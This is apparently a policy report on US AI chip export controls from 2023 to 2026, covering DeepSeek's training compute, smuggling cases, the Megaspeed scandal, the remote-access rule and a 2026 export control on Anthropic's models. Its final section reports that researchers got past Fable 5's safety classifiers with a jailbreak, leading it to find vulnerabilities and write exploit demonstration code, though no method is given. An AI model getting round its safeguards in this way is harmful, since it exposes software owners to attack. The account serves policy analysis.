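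SMIC expected to reach 50,000 7-nanometre wafers a month by the end of 2025, according to Allen. That would be enough for millions of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips a year if SMIC made nothing else, which he thought unlikely. American officials expected far fewer, putting Huawei's output for the year at no more than 200,000 AI chips, according to a Bloomberg report that the House Select Committee on the CCP (2025) cited in a July letter to the Commerce Department. In a letter of 12 December 2025, more than two years after the Mate 60 Pro's release, the committee added that analysts at TechInsights had traced critical components of the 910C, Huawei's best-known AI chip, to TSMC in Taiwan and to Samsung and SK Hynix in South Korea.

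### What DeepSeek reported

DeepSeek is a subsidiary of High-Flyer, a Chinese hedge fund that uses AI to trade. It released its V3 model in late December 2024 and R1, which works through a problem in writing before it answers, on 20 January 2025. A week later, Nvidia lost more than $600 billion in market value in a single day.

Much of the alarm came from one number. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* describes a cluster of 2,048 H800s and counts 2.664 million chip-hours for the main training, 119,000 for teaching the model to handle longer texts and 5,000 for the final tuning. The total is 2.788 million chip-hours. At an assumed rental price of $2 an hour, that comes to $5.576 million. DeepSeek stated that the figure left out earlier research and experiments. (Allen says it also leaves out the tuning after the main training, but the company's table includes it.)

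The chip-hours are believable. V3 is a "mixture of experts", a model divided into many parts of which only a few work at any moment. It has 671 billion parameters, or weights, but uses only 37 billion of them for each token, or fragment of text. It trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. A common rule of thumb puts training at six operations per active parameter per token:

6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 operations

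Spread over 2.664 million chip-hours, this total is about 343 trillion operations per second for each chip, roughly a sixth of the H800's theoretical 8-bit peak. That rate is not suspicious. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) uses different assumptions to estimate about 2.5 million hours and concludes that DeepSeek's result was consistent with the known scaling laws.

The $5.6 million is a poor measure of what DeepSeek needed to build V3. Relying on anonymous sources, the consulting firm SemiAnalysis estimated that DeepSeek and its parent had about 10,000 H800s, 10,000 H100s, 30,000 H20s and 10,000 older A100s, and had spent $1.63 billion on servers. If the estimate is right, some of those chips reached DeepSeek illegally, since Nvidia could never legally sell the H100 in China.

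### The H20 licence and its reversal

Two American think tanks used the DeepSeek news to call for export controls on the H20. The Foundation for American Innovation's *DeepSeek’s Success Reinforces the Case for Export Controls* (2025), published ten days after R1, argued that DeepSeek's engineering made up for the weaknesses of such chips. A week later RAND made a more technical case. A model like R1 generates a lot of text for each answer, so more of its computing happens after training, when people use it. At that stage the speed of a chip's memory often matters more than the speed of its arithmetic, and the 2023 thresholds did not cover memory. BIS had restricted exports of high-bandwidth memory to China in December 2024, but Nvidia could still ship that memory there inside a finished H20.

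On 9 April 2025, 79 days after R1's release, the government told Nvidia that the H20 would need a licence. The evidence that DeepSeek caused this is circumstantial: the timing, the public calls for a control and the estimate that DeepSeek held 30,000 of the chips. The official reason, as Nvidia reported it to investors, was the risk that the chips would end up in a Chinese supercomputer. The memory argument could also have been made before R1's release, because it followed from BIS's December rule. DeepSeek probably made the H20 a higher priority, but no official statement confirms this.

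In July Nvidia said that the Commerce Department would let it resume H20 sales to China, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick described the decision as part of negotiations with Beijing over rare earth minerals, according to Nextgov's *Resuming NVIDIA’s AI chip sales to China could weaken US leadership* (2025). The House Select Committee on the CCP asked for the rationale, including "an assessment of what has changed since the decision to ban H20s". Lutnick's account suggests that the trade talks prompted the reversal, rather than a new assessment of the chip.

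In August BIS approved sales of the H20 and of a comparable AMD chip, the MI308, on condition that the government receive 15 per cent of the proceeds. The Congressional Research Service pointed to two possible legal obstacles. The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, and the 2018 export control law forbids BIS to charge fees for considering or issuing licences. The licence requirement had the same scope as in April, but the government was now willing to grant licences. In December 2025 President Trump announced a similar arrangement for the much stronger H200, with a 25 per cent share, as Nextgov's *Lawmakers worry over new rule that will allow sales of Nvidia’s H200* (2026) reports.

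### Did scarcity help DeepSeek?

Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) argued that the controls might be speeding up the progress they were meant to slow. Engineers who cannot get more chips have to use the ones they have more efficiently, while American companies with plenty of computing power feel less pressure to do so. On this view, China would eventually make its own leading chips and then have both the hardware and the better algorithms. Brookings said its argument depended on DeepSeek's cost claims being accurate.

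RAND, CSIS and the Foundation for American Innovation all replied that DeepSeek had trained V3 on chips that an early gap in the rules had allowed, and that a shortage of computing power was still its main constraint. RAND and CSIS also denied that scarcity explained DeepSeek's efficiency, though the Foundation for American Innovation granted that the controls had forced it to search for tricks. RAND noted that better algorithms had halved the computing power needed for a given result about every eight months for twelve years, which is 18 halvings, or a 262,000-fold saving. If scarcity produced better ideas, small start-ups would be leading the field. CSIS added that Nvidia could not make enough chips to meet demand, so every chip it did not sell to China went to another customer, usually an American one.

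Brookings was right that scarcity shaped V3, but the model's details suggest that scarcity didn't make it cheap to train. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B took 30.84 million chip-hours on H100s, about eleven times V3's total, and *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) rates its performance as comparable or worse. Zhao and colleagues calculate that training takes about 250 billion operations per token for V3 and 2,448 billion for the Llama model. Since the two models trained on similar amounts of text, this tenfold difference accounts for nearly all of the gap in chip-hours. It comes mainly from V3's mixture-of-experts design, an approach Google researchers had used in large language models by 2021, before the chip controls existed. The H800's slow link forced DeepSeek to find ingenious ways of running that design without losing much time, but these mostly recovered performance that Nvidia had removed from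 the chip.

The claim about the early gap has held up well. Chinese companies besides DeepSeek also benefited, and the H800s stayed useful long after BIS banned further sales. *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026) lists two other Chinese models from 2025 that depended on them. Baidu used 2,016 H800s for ERNIE 4.5, and the start-up MiniMax used 512 for three weeks to train its M1 model to reason, at a cost of about $530,000.

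However, a faster rule seems more likely to have delayed V3 and raised its cost than to have stopped it. RAND argued that DeepSeek would have had more difficulty if it had needed to train on H20s. By RAND's ratio, matching the raw computing power of 2,048 H800s would take about 13,700 H20s, and SemiAnalysis thought DeepSeek had 30,000. Coordinating so many chips would have wasted some of that power, and DeepSeek may not have had them all in time.

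The best evidence of a shortage of computing power comes from Liang, who said in July 2024 that money had never been DeepSeek's problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem". He had no obvious reason to praise American policy, though he did have an interest in seeing the bans lifted. After R1's success, DeepSeek suffered outages and temporarily stopped accepting new users. The company blamed cyberattacks, but CSIS thought a shortage of computing capacity was more likely. Cheaper models did not reduce demand for chips elsewhere either. Microsoft, Google, Meta and Amazon raised their planned spending on chips and data centres for 2025 by nearly 50 per cent, and Amazon's rental price for an H100 rose.

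Neither side's forecast has had a fair test since. The Foundation for American Innovation predicted that the controls would constrain China more as its stockpiled chips aged and the chips it could not buy improved. Washington then approved exports of the H20 and the H200, so Chinese progress after August 2025 is weak evidence of what the 2023 rule would have done unchanged. Brookings expected China to make leading chips of its own, but the foreign parts in Huawei's 910C show that it had not done so by late 2025. Both identified the same weakness in the controls: Chinese companies could rent restricted chips in other countries. BIS acted on that in November 2026, 22 months after they wrote.

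### The lithography prototype

To mass-produce chips much finer than 7 nanometres, manufacturers use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography, which prints circuits with light of a very short wavelength. Only the Dutch company ASML sells the machines, and export controls have kept them all out of China. China nearly got some in early 2020, when ASML was ready to ship them, according to Allen's industry sources. ASML's chief executive has said that the ban would leave China 10 to 15 years behind the West.

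In December 2025 Reuters reported that Chinese engineers had built a prototype EUV machine in Shenzhen. It could generate EUV light but had not yet produced working chips. No change in US equipment controls appears to have followed. BIS continued to add nobody to the Entity List until at least July 2026, so it listed no organisation for its part in the project in the first seven months. Its main AI measures of 2026 dealt with chip licences, Anthropic's models and rented computing power. There was also little left to ban, since China already could not buy a complete EUV machine. BIS and its Dutch and Japanese counterparts could still restrict components, repair services and the engineers who know how the machines work, but these are all harder to stop at a border than a bus-sized machine.

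## What happens when chips or computing power reach China through third countries?

Chinese companies have obtained controlled chips, or the use of them, outside China in four main ways. Some had a foreign factory make chips under another company's name, some bought chips from resellers who hid the destination, some bought them through their own subsidiaries abroad, and some rented chips in foreign data centres. Renting was generally legal until November 2026, even though it gave companies computing power that BIS meant to deny them. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework and the Foundry Due Diligence Rule* judged that two American rules of January 2025 together closed most of these loopholes. The government dropped the broader rule in May 2025.

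### Chips made in Taiwan for Huawei

In October 2024 TechInsights, a Canadian firm that takes electronics apart, opened one of Huawei's Ascend 910B AI processors and found a TSMC-made die, the piece of silicon that carries a chip's circuits. US rules had barred TSMC from making advanced chips for Huawei since 2020, and TSMC said it had not supplied Huawei since September of that year. Reuters reported that the die matched one TSMC had made for Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer, and that TSMC had stopped shipping to Sophgo. Sophgo denied any business relationship with Huawei.

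BIS responded first with a letter to TSMC. According to Reuters, the letter required a licence for AI chips of 7 nanometres or below bound for Chinese customers, and TSMC told those customers that it would stop deliveries from 11 November. The response came about three weeks after the first press reports.

By then Huawei already had its dies, and BIS could block further orders but had no way to recover them. Allen's 2025 CSIS report cites government officials who said that TSMC had made more than 2 million of the dies and that Huawei held them all. The newer Ascend 910C uses two dies, so Huawei could build up to a million of those processors, minus any lost in packaging. American officials thought Huawei could make 200,000 chips in 2025, so a million would equal five years of output at that rate.

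### How the foundry rule works

A foundry makes chips to other companies' designs. Whether such a chip needs a licence depends on its total processing performance (TPP) and performance density, which the designer knows better than the foundry. CSIS notes that a Chinese buyer could therefore give the foundry the wrong classification and get a controlled chip made.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) took effect on 16 January 2025, three months after the discovery. BIS presented it as an answer to public requests for more due diligence procedures, though it fits the Sophgo case closely. The rule reverses the burden of proof:

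1. The foundry checks whether it is making a logic chip at 16 or 14 nanometres or below, or with non-planar transistors.
2. If so, it must presume that the chip belongs to the top tier of control (3A090.a) and is meant for data centres. It then needs a licence wherever BIS requires one for such chips.
3. It can set the presumption aside if BIS has approved the designer, or if the designer counts as "authorised", a status open to companies based in Taiwan and in most allied countries.
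4. For any other designer, somebody trustworthy has to count transistors. The presumption falls if the foundry packages the chip itself outside China, or an approved packaging company does, and attests that the finished chip has fewer than 30 billion. The ceiling for chips without high-bandwidth memory rises to 35 billion in 2027 and 40 billion in 2029.

A foundry can estimate a chip's transistor count without trusting its customer, because it knows the die's area and how densely its own process packs transistors. Nvidia lists the H100 as having 80 billion transistors on 814 square millimetres, or about 98 million per square millimetre. At that density, a chip would reach the 30 billion limit at around 305 square millimetres. Apple's 2023 phone processor, with 19 billion transistors, would fall under the limit, and Nvidia's A100, with 54 billion, would exceed it.

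The count doesn't measure what a chip can do, so the rule also catches large but harmless chips from unknown designers. The rule also depends on the designer being who it claims to be. In November 2026 BIS removed some of the alternatives in the fourth step for designers that are neither approved nor authorised, depending on where the designer or its parent company is based. BIS wanted to see more of what companies from certain countries order from factories elsewhere.

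### The country tiers of January 2025

The AI Diffusion Rule, which BIS published a day before the foundry rule, covered finished chips. Until then, an exporter could send an H100 to most of the world without a licence. Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* describes how BIS made the licence requirement for advanced chips worldwide, then divided countries into three groups and softened the requirement for two of them.

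The United States and 18 allies and partners, including Japan, Britain, Germany and Taiwan, could receive chips almost freely. For some transactions, the buyer had to certify that it would not pass the chips outside the group, which according to JD Supra included renting them out over a network. If an order exceeded 253,000,000 TPP, BIS had to receive the certification before the first shipment. China, Russia and the other countries under US arms embargoes remained excluded.

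Everyone else fell in the middle, from Singapore and Malaysia to India, Switzerland and Poland. BIS set a ceiling for each of these countries of 790,000,000 TPP up to the end of 2027:

790,000,000 / 15,832 ≈ 49,900 H100s

A buyer could also import up to 26,900,000 TPP a year, or about 1,700 H100s, without counting towards the ceiling. Data-centre companies that met security conditions could apply for their own, much larger allowances.

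The ceilings would have limited diversion even if no one detected it, since a country that can import only 50,000 chips cannot pass on 200,000. But they would also have restricted honest buyers. Nvidia called the rule overreach and said the outgoing administration had drafted it in secret, and several governments in the middle group objected to being put there.

The new administration announced on 13 May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, two days before exporters had to comply with most of it. In *What’s Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*, Jenner & Block expected government-to-government negotiations over access to American computing power to replace it. At the same time, BIS issued guidance saying that exporters might need a licence for chips used in AI training. No replacement rule came for 18 months. Bloomberg Government's *US Mulls Requiring Permits for Global Nvidia, AMD AI Chip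 Sales* (2026) reported on 6 March that Commerce officials had drafted one that would have required permission to export AI chips anywhere in the world. They withdrew it a week later, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Withdraws Draft Rule That Called for Global AI Chip Permits* (2026).

### The gap an unenforced rule left behind

Since November 2023, exporters had needed a licence to sell advanced chips to any company headquartered in China, or whose ultimate parent was, even if the chips went to Malaysia. The Diffusion Rule formally replaced that requirement with a worldwide licence requirement. After May 2025, it was unclear whether the older requirement still applied. Morrison Foerster describes a "lack of clarity" about every part of the Diffusion Rule that had restated earlier policy.

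On 31 May 2026, more than a year later, BIS issued guidance that the 2023 requirement remained in force, as Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* explains. A bureau spokesperson said the guidance only clarified requirements "in place since 2023", according to Quartz (2026). Chris McGuire, a former State Department official, disagreed, saying the gap had let foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies buy Blackwell chips, the generation after the H100, without a licence, "very likely at scale". Freifeld's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms* reports that the guidance did not make data centres stop using chips they already had, or cut off servicing.

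Nobody has published a count of the chips that moved this way. BIS and McGuire disagree about whether the sales were legal. If they were violations, as BIS holds, then BIS failed to prevent them for a year. Chinese companies had the chips either way, so the dispute matters mainly for whether BIS can punish the sellers.

### How many chips were smuggled?

The best-known estimate comes from Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), published by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. They estimate that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with a median of 140,000. Nobody can count undetected shipments, so they worked from news reports and other public evidence about individual deals and sellers. The top of their range is tens of times the bottom, so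 the median is only a rough guide.

The Financial Times drew on sales contracts, company filings and people involved in the trade. In July 2025 it reported that at least $1 billion worth of Nvidia's advanced chips had reached China in the three months after Washington restricted the H20. At an assumed $40,000 a chip, including its share of the server, that is 25,000 chips in a quarter, or 100,000 a year. The two estimates cover different periods and use different evidence, so their rough agreement gives some support to a figure around 100,000. But both depend on journalists and their sources, and black-market prices vary widely.

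Nvidia has long disputed that its chips are being diverted to China. Jensen Huang, then its chief executive, said in May 2025 that there was no evidence of any diversion of AI chips. The company argues that its largest systems are too heavy and too dependent on official support to be worth smuggling. Court cases since then make Huang's claim hard to sustain.

Federal prosecutors in California charged two Chinese nationals in August 2025 with shipping H100s and other chips through freight companies in Singapore and Malaysia. In November prosecutors in Florida charged four people over a scheme that had allegedly already sent 400 A100s to China, partly through a company that claimed to deal in property. The first large case to produce a guilty plea was in Texas. In December the Justice Department announced that Alan Hao Hsu and his company, Hao Global, had admitted their part in exporting or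 trying to export at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s. Prosecutors accused others in the same investigation of putting false labels on the chips.

In March 2026, prosecutors in New York brought a much larger case. They charged three people linked to the American server maker Super Micro, including one of its founders, over $2.5 billion in server sales to a company in Southeast Asia. They alleged that at least $510 million worth of the servers went on to China within a few weeks in the spring of 2025, and that the defendants set up dummy servers to satisfy inspectors. The prosecutors did not charge Super Micro itself.

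At the same assumed price, the Texas case involves about 4,000 chips and the $510 million in the New York case about 13,000. The cases account for only a fraction of the median estimate. This could be because investigators catch a minority of smugglers or because the estimate is too high.

### Megaspeed and Nvidia's chief executive

Megaspeed International is a Singapore company that rents computing power to Chinese firms from data centres in Southeast Asia. American officials suspect that it also sent Nvidia chips into China. The renting was generally lawful at the time, but shipping the chips without a licence would have been illegal.

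According to a joint statement from the Commerce and Justice departments, carried in the Associated Press report *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (ABC News, 2026), Commerce opened an investigation in 2024 and asked Nvidia for its records on Megaspeed in May 2025. The departments said that in June Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed, and American agents and Singapore police inspected the company's sites and interviewed its former leader, the Chinese businesswoman Alice Huang. The Justice Department then took over the criminal investigation.

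The scandal became public in November 2026, when Jensen Huang admitted an affair with Alice Huang. *Bessent puts Megaspeed heat on Lutnick* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the US government had identified her as a suspected Chinese intelligence asset. *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang resigns in big blow to AI boom* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that Jensen Huang resigned on 12 November and also left the board. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) cites reports that Alice Huang helped broker $12 billion in deals between the two companies.

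Jensen Huang's admission and resignation are established, but public evidence for the rest was thin in mid-November. Officials suspect that Alice Huang worked for Chinese intelligence, and the Justice Department was still saying only that criminal conduct by Megaspeed "may have occurred". Singapore confirmed only that it had investigated possible false declarations about servers exported through its territory to Malaysia. Megaspeed said that it takes its duty to comply with US export controls "extremely seriously", according to *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang resigns after his affair raises national security concerns* (2026), a reprinted Associated Press report. None of the published evidence shows that the affair influenced a sale.

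The stronger evidence concerns the Commerce Department's delay. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on television on 13 November that his department, State, Defense and the US Trade Representative had wanted Megaspeed on the Entity List "for months, but Commerce has the pen". *Scoop*, an Axios report by Curi and Caputo (2026), cites unnamed sources who said that White House and intelligence officials had pressed Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick since autumn 2025, and that he resisted for fear of escalating the trade war. It also cites a New York Times report that Jeffrey Kessler, head of BIS, abruptly stopped an investigation into Megaspeed after Nvidia intervened. According to Business Standard's *Lutnick stalled Trump's crackdown on diversion of Nvidia chips to China* (2026), President Trump had authorised a crackdown on suspected diverters three times in 2026. Trump suggested on 16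 November that Lutnick might have held back to avoid a "blow up" with Beijing, and said he understood both sides.

Under the committee's rules, Commerce could not have blocked a listing alone, because State, Defense and Treasury together would have had three of the five votes on the Entity List committee. But the 30-day limit for a vote starts only when the chair, a Commerce official, circulates a proposal. Bessent's remark about the pen suggests that the process stalled at or before that stage, although no official has described what happened inside the committee.

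### Was the November rule a response to the scandal?

BIS released a new rule on remote access within days of Huang's resignation and filed it for public inspection on 16 November. Dille (2026), in *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, an article for the trade publication Nextgov, calls it the first policy response to the scandal. That order of events is correct, but officials were already working on a rule in late August, more than two months before the affair became public, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Working on AI Rule to Curb China’s Remote Access*. The law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* calls the rule "long-awaited", and few agencies could write its 132 pages in a week.

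The scandal probably affected the rule's timing, and perhaps more. The Bureau of Industry and Security said in its announcement that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written and directed the rule. Agencies do not usually disclaim authorship of their own regulations. The announcement came days after Bessent's public complaint, which suggests that the White House had taken some control of the matter from Commerce. Morrison Foerster says the industry had expected some of the provisions but not others, so officials may have widened the draft late.

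The response therefore took about a week, counting from Huang's admission, or about two years, counting from the start of the Megaspeed investigation. The second figure is more useful for understanding how the controls work, because officials had most of the relevant facts by mid-2025 and the scandal put pressure on them to act.

### What the rule of 19 November 2026 requires

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) is an interim final rule that took effect when it was published on 19 November. The bureau is taking comments until 19 January 2027.

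Its main provision is an end-use control. An exporter needs a licence to send advanced chips, or computers that contain them, to a data centre anywhere abroad if it has "knowledge" that the centre will supply a significant volume of computing power to companies headquartered, or with an ultimate parent, in China, Macau or another arms-embargoed country. "Significant" means more than 12,000,000 TPP in total. The control also covers computing power supplied through an intermediary. BIS will decide applications case by case, so the rule is not designed to end the trade.

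Several details make the control harder to avoid. The threshold applies to a single data centre or to a group of linked ones, which Morrison Foerster describes as sites networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. The control also covers later changes of use. If an operator in Malaysia buys chips for local customers and then rents them to a Chinese company above the threshold, it needs a licence at that point, even if it was not a party to the original export. A seller also cannot avoid the control by building the chips into a foreign-made server, because the usual exemption for foreign goods with a small share of American content does not apply.

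Data centres that already supplied Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions". The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, the software that online shops and social media companies use to choose what each user sees. BIS considers these systems less of a threat to national security.

A separate provision on smuggling now requires exporters to get a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever the end customer is, because BIS sees a higher than normal risk of diversion there. Companies with American headquarters or an American parent are exempt if the exporter reports the transaction. The Commerce Secretary can add countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the national security adviser. BIS also threatened countries that tolerate evasion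 with import restrictions and a lower status in the export control system.

The rule formally removed most of the Diffusion Rule 22 months after it was published. BIS kept the worldwide reach of the foreign direct product rule for advanced chips. It reduced the country tiers to a list of five places that need closer watching, with no limit on how much each may buy.

### What fits under 12,000,000 TPP

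An operator can stay just below the threshold with 757 H100s:

757 × 15,832 = 11,984,824

One more chip brings the total to 12,000,656. Newer chips use up the allowance faster. Nvidia's B200 performs about 4,500 trillion 8-bit operations a second without sparsity, which gives it a TPP of 36,000, so the allowance covers 333 of them.

| Quantity | TPP | Equivalent in H100s |
|---|---|---|
| November 2026 threshold | 12,000,000 | 757 |
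| Diffusion Rule, yearly small-order allowance | 26,900,000 | 1,699 |
| DeepSeek's cluster for V3 | 32,400,000 | 2,048 |
| Diffusion Rule, advance certificate for allies | 253,000,000 | 15,980 |
| Diffusion Rule, ceiling for a middle-group country | 790,000,000 | 49,899 |

BIS has set the threshold low by the standards of the largest AI companies, but it leaves room for real work. The 512 H800s on which MiniMax trained its M1 model to reason come to about 8,100,000 TPP, so a Chinese company could rent their equivalent abroad without a licence. DeepSeek's V3 cluster was nearly three times too big. But the main training of V3 took 2.664 million chip-hours, and 757 H100s running without a break would get through that in

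2,664,000 / 757 ≈ 3,519 hours

or about 147 days. The original run took 54. A patient developer could therefore repeat the work of late 2024 under the threshold, and would fall further behind with anything much larger.

Operators and their Chinese customers have several ways to stay below the threshold, none of which is evasion if the sites really are separate. The simplest is for an operator to cap what it rents to Chinese customers at each site. A company with several data centres can also cut the links between them, and Morrison Foerster advises such companies to consider keeping the machines that serve Chinese customers apart from the rest. A Chinese developer can rent 700 chips from each of several unrelated operators and spread its training across them. Training would be slower because the sites would exchange results over slow connections, but the developer could run separate experiments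 or answer users' questions with little loss of speed.

Customers could also use deception to get around the rule. A customer might describe a training run as work on a recommender system, which uses the same chips, or rent through a company with no visible Chinese parent. The rule requires data centres, foundries and chip exporters to investigate their customers' direct and indirect ownership, but customers can still lie when an operator asks the right questions.

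### Can BIS regulate a remote login?

BIS argues that the rule is a "logical extension" of the existing controls. An exporter already needed a licence to sell an H100 to a Chinese company's subsidiary in Malaysia, but a Malaysian company could buy one and rent it to the same subsidiary. The subsidiary could train the same model either way. BIS fears that such models could support weapons development, cyber-espionage and disinformation, and on that view it makes little difference who owns the chip.

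Remote access is legally difficult for BIS to control because the agency regulates exports, and its own advisory opinions had excluded cloud computing. When news of the draft came out in August, Gear Live cited an attorney's remark that Commerce had traditionally regulated goods in transit rather than access to them. The House had tried to settle the question on 13 January 2026 by passing the Remote Access Security Act, 369 votes to 22. The bill would amend the 2018 export control law to let BIS regulate remote access, license it and impose penalties, as Mondaq's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* explains. The Senate had not voted on its version by the summer.

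In the same month that the House voted to restrict Chinese companies from renting chips, including the H200, BIS eased the licensing of H200 sales to China. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* described the two moves as mixed signals.

BIS got around the missing authority by regulating the chip. The licence requirement applies when someone exports the hardware, or transfers it abroad, knowing how a data centre will use it. BIS's authority over new deliveries is fairly secure, since it has long controlled exports by end use. Existing data centres are harder to regulate because their chips have already arrived and may not move again. The 90-day provision threatens their operators with restrictions on future exports, which is a serious threat only to companies that need to keep buying chips. The rule also appears not to cover Chinese companies that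 rent chips in the United States, because the hardware never leaves the country. The House bill would give BIS more direct power over access itself.

Industry's most pointed objection is to what Morrison Foerster calls BIS's "significant but contestable assertions" about the legal status of earlier data-centre projects that gave Chinese companies remote access. Operators who relied on the advisory opinions could face penalties for business they believed was legal. The firm also recommends that companies consider commenting on the threshold and on how linked sites are added up, and it warns that the rule has major implications for many industries. Chip buyers in the five added countries could also complain that a Malaysian data-centre company now needs a licence where an American competitor nearby may not.

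Enforcement will depend on facts that are hard for regulators to check. Customs officers can inspect a crate of chips, but a buyer of computing time appears only as a name on a contract, and its usage can change by the hour. Grunewald and Fist found that BIS had a single export control officer for all of Southeast Asia and Australasia. Under the new rule, BIS relies mostly on data centres to identify their own customers, though they earn money from the customers they would have to turn away. Bills in the Senate would have the Commerce Department track the chips themselves.

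The Megaspeed case raises a different doubt, about whether BIS will act on the information it has. By June 2025 it had an investigation, an on-site inspection and Nvidia's decision to stop selling to the company. Bessent said 17 months later that Commerce still had not listed Megaspeed, though other departments wanted it to. BIS published the new rule on remote access in the week that Trump travelled to Asia expecting to meet Xi Jinping, China's leader, for the third time that year. Officials who delayed one listing to protect the relationship with Xi will also decide, case by case, which data centres may keep serving Chinese customers.

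## What happened when the United States put an AI model under export control overnight?

In June 2026 the Commerce Department put two AI models under export control in about a day, whereas officials had taken about two years to turn what they knew about Megaspeed into a rule. The department sent a letter to the models' developer, Anthropic, which switched both off for every user in the world within five hours. The department lifted the controls after 18 days, before any court had decided whether they were legal.

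### From release to shutdown

In April 2026 Anthropic gave a small group of companies access to its Mythos model so they could find and fix security flaws in their own software. Anthropic thought a wider release was too risky because the model was so good at finding such flaws. About 200 firms had access by early June, according to Wingrove and Metz (2026), in *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*.

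On Tuesday 9 June Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, which share one underlying model. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and went only to trusted partners for defensive work, while Fable 5 went to the public with several layers of protection. These include classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that monitor each conversation and block requests that look like hacking.

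Within two days, researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, found a jailbreak, a method of getting past such safeguards. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) gives the fullest reconstruction of what followed. Amazon told Anthropic about the jailbreak. On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, brought it up during a call with White House officials about something else, and they encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Jassy spoke to Bessent the same day and stressed that he was worried about the hacking abilities of all the leading models, including those from Anthropic's rivals.

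Accounts of Friday 12 June differ. An official quoted in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) described hours of talks early that day in which the government failed to get Anthropic to withdraw the model. A company source told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m. and gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a "national security threat" without giving details. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time, and users had lost access by about 10 p.m. The response came about a day after Jassy's call to Bessent.

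News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a reprinted Bloomberg report, quotes the letter's central sentence, which required Anthropic to apply for an "individually-validated license" before any export of the models "to any destination worldwide or to any ‘foreign person’ wherever located". "Foreign person" includes organisations incorporated abroad as well as individuals, so the requirement covered a hospital in London, a Canadian engineer in San Francisco and Anthropic's own foreign staff. It also applied to destinations, so it apparently covered an American who opened Fable 5 in Paris.

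### Two accounts of the danger

Lutnick gave only a general reason in the letter. The Miami Herald's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a Reuters report, describes it as a fear that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern could use the models. Anthropic complained that it received no specifics.

David Sacks, a White House adviser, gave a fuller account on social media the next day. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, quotes his claim that the jailbreak allowed the "operability of a cyber weapon". Sacks wrote that a trusted partner of both the government and Anthropic had found the jailbreak. He said the government had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix it or withdraw the model, and that officials reluctantly imposed the control after Amodei refused. A source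 familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that Anthropic could have avoided the episode by pausing access or starting on a fix.

Anthropic thought the finding was minor. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published that Friday, the company said the demonstration had turned up a few simple, already known vulnerabilities that other public models could find without a jailbreak. On 30 June, it reported more tests. In Amazon's report, Fable 5 had identified several vulnerabilities and, in one case, had written code to show how an attacker could exploit one. Weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities, and every model Anthropic tried, at least eight in all, could write the same demonstration code.

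Katie Moussouris, who heads the security firm Luta Security, read Amazon's report after Anthropic gave it to her. She told Axios that the government's response "seems way out of line" with the report's contents. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed a letter asking for the restrictions to end.

The public evidence favours Anthropic on what the jailbreak released, although most of it comes from the company's own tests. But officials seem to have been more worried about the abilities that the safeguards were blocking. One told Axios that other companies' models did not pose the same threat because they were less capable than Mythos. Anthropic says that Mythos 5 finds and exploits vulnerabilities better than any other model and all but the most skilled people. It also expects someone to eventually find a "universal" jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of harmful abilities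 at once. An official who saw a small gap in the safeguards two days after release could reasonably worry that a larger one would follow.

But that argument would apply to every model of similar strength. Anthropic said that no developer could yet prevent all jailbreaks, and that the same standard would stop new releases across the industry.

Several other claims about the government's motives each come from a single report with unnamed sources. Semafor reported that the government suspected a Chinese-linked group had already used the jailbreak. Nolan (2026), in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*, notes that Semafor could not establish what evidence the government had, and that Anthropic said the White House never raised Chinese access in their talks. Politico reported that the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the model, which would make Jassy's warning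 less accidental than it appears in Herrera and Nolan's version.

The Washington Post reported that the National Security Agency had been pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. According to the Post, Anthropic had lost officials' trust by adding about 50 organisations to the 111 the government had approved for access to Mythos. One was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of ties to China. A source close to Anthropic told Herrera and Nolan that the company had quickly cut off a telecommunications firm when the government asked. Other outlets named SK Telecom, which denied any link with China. If the Post is right, officials already wanted export controls, and Amazon's report gave them an occasion to impose them.

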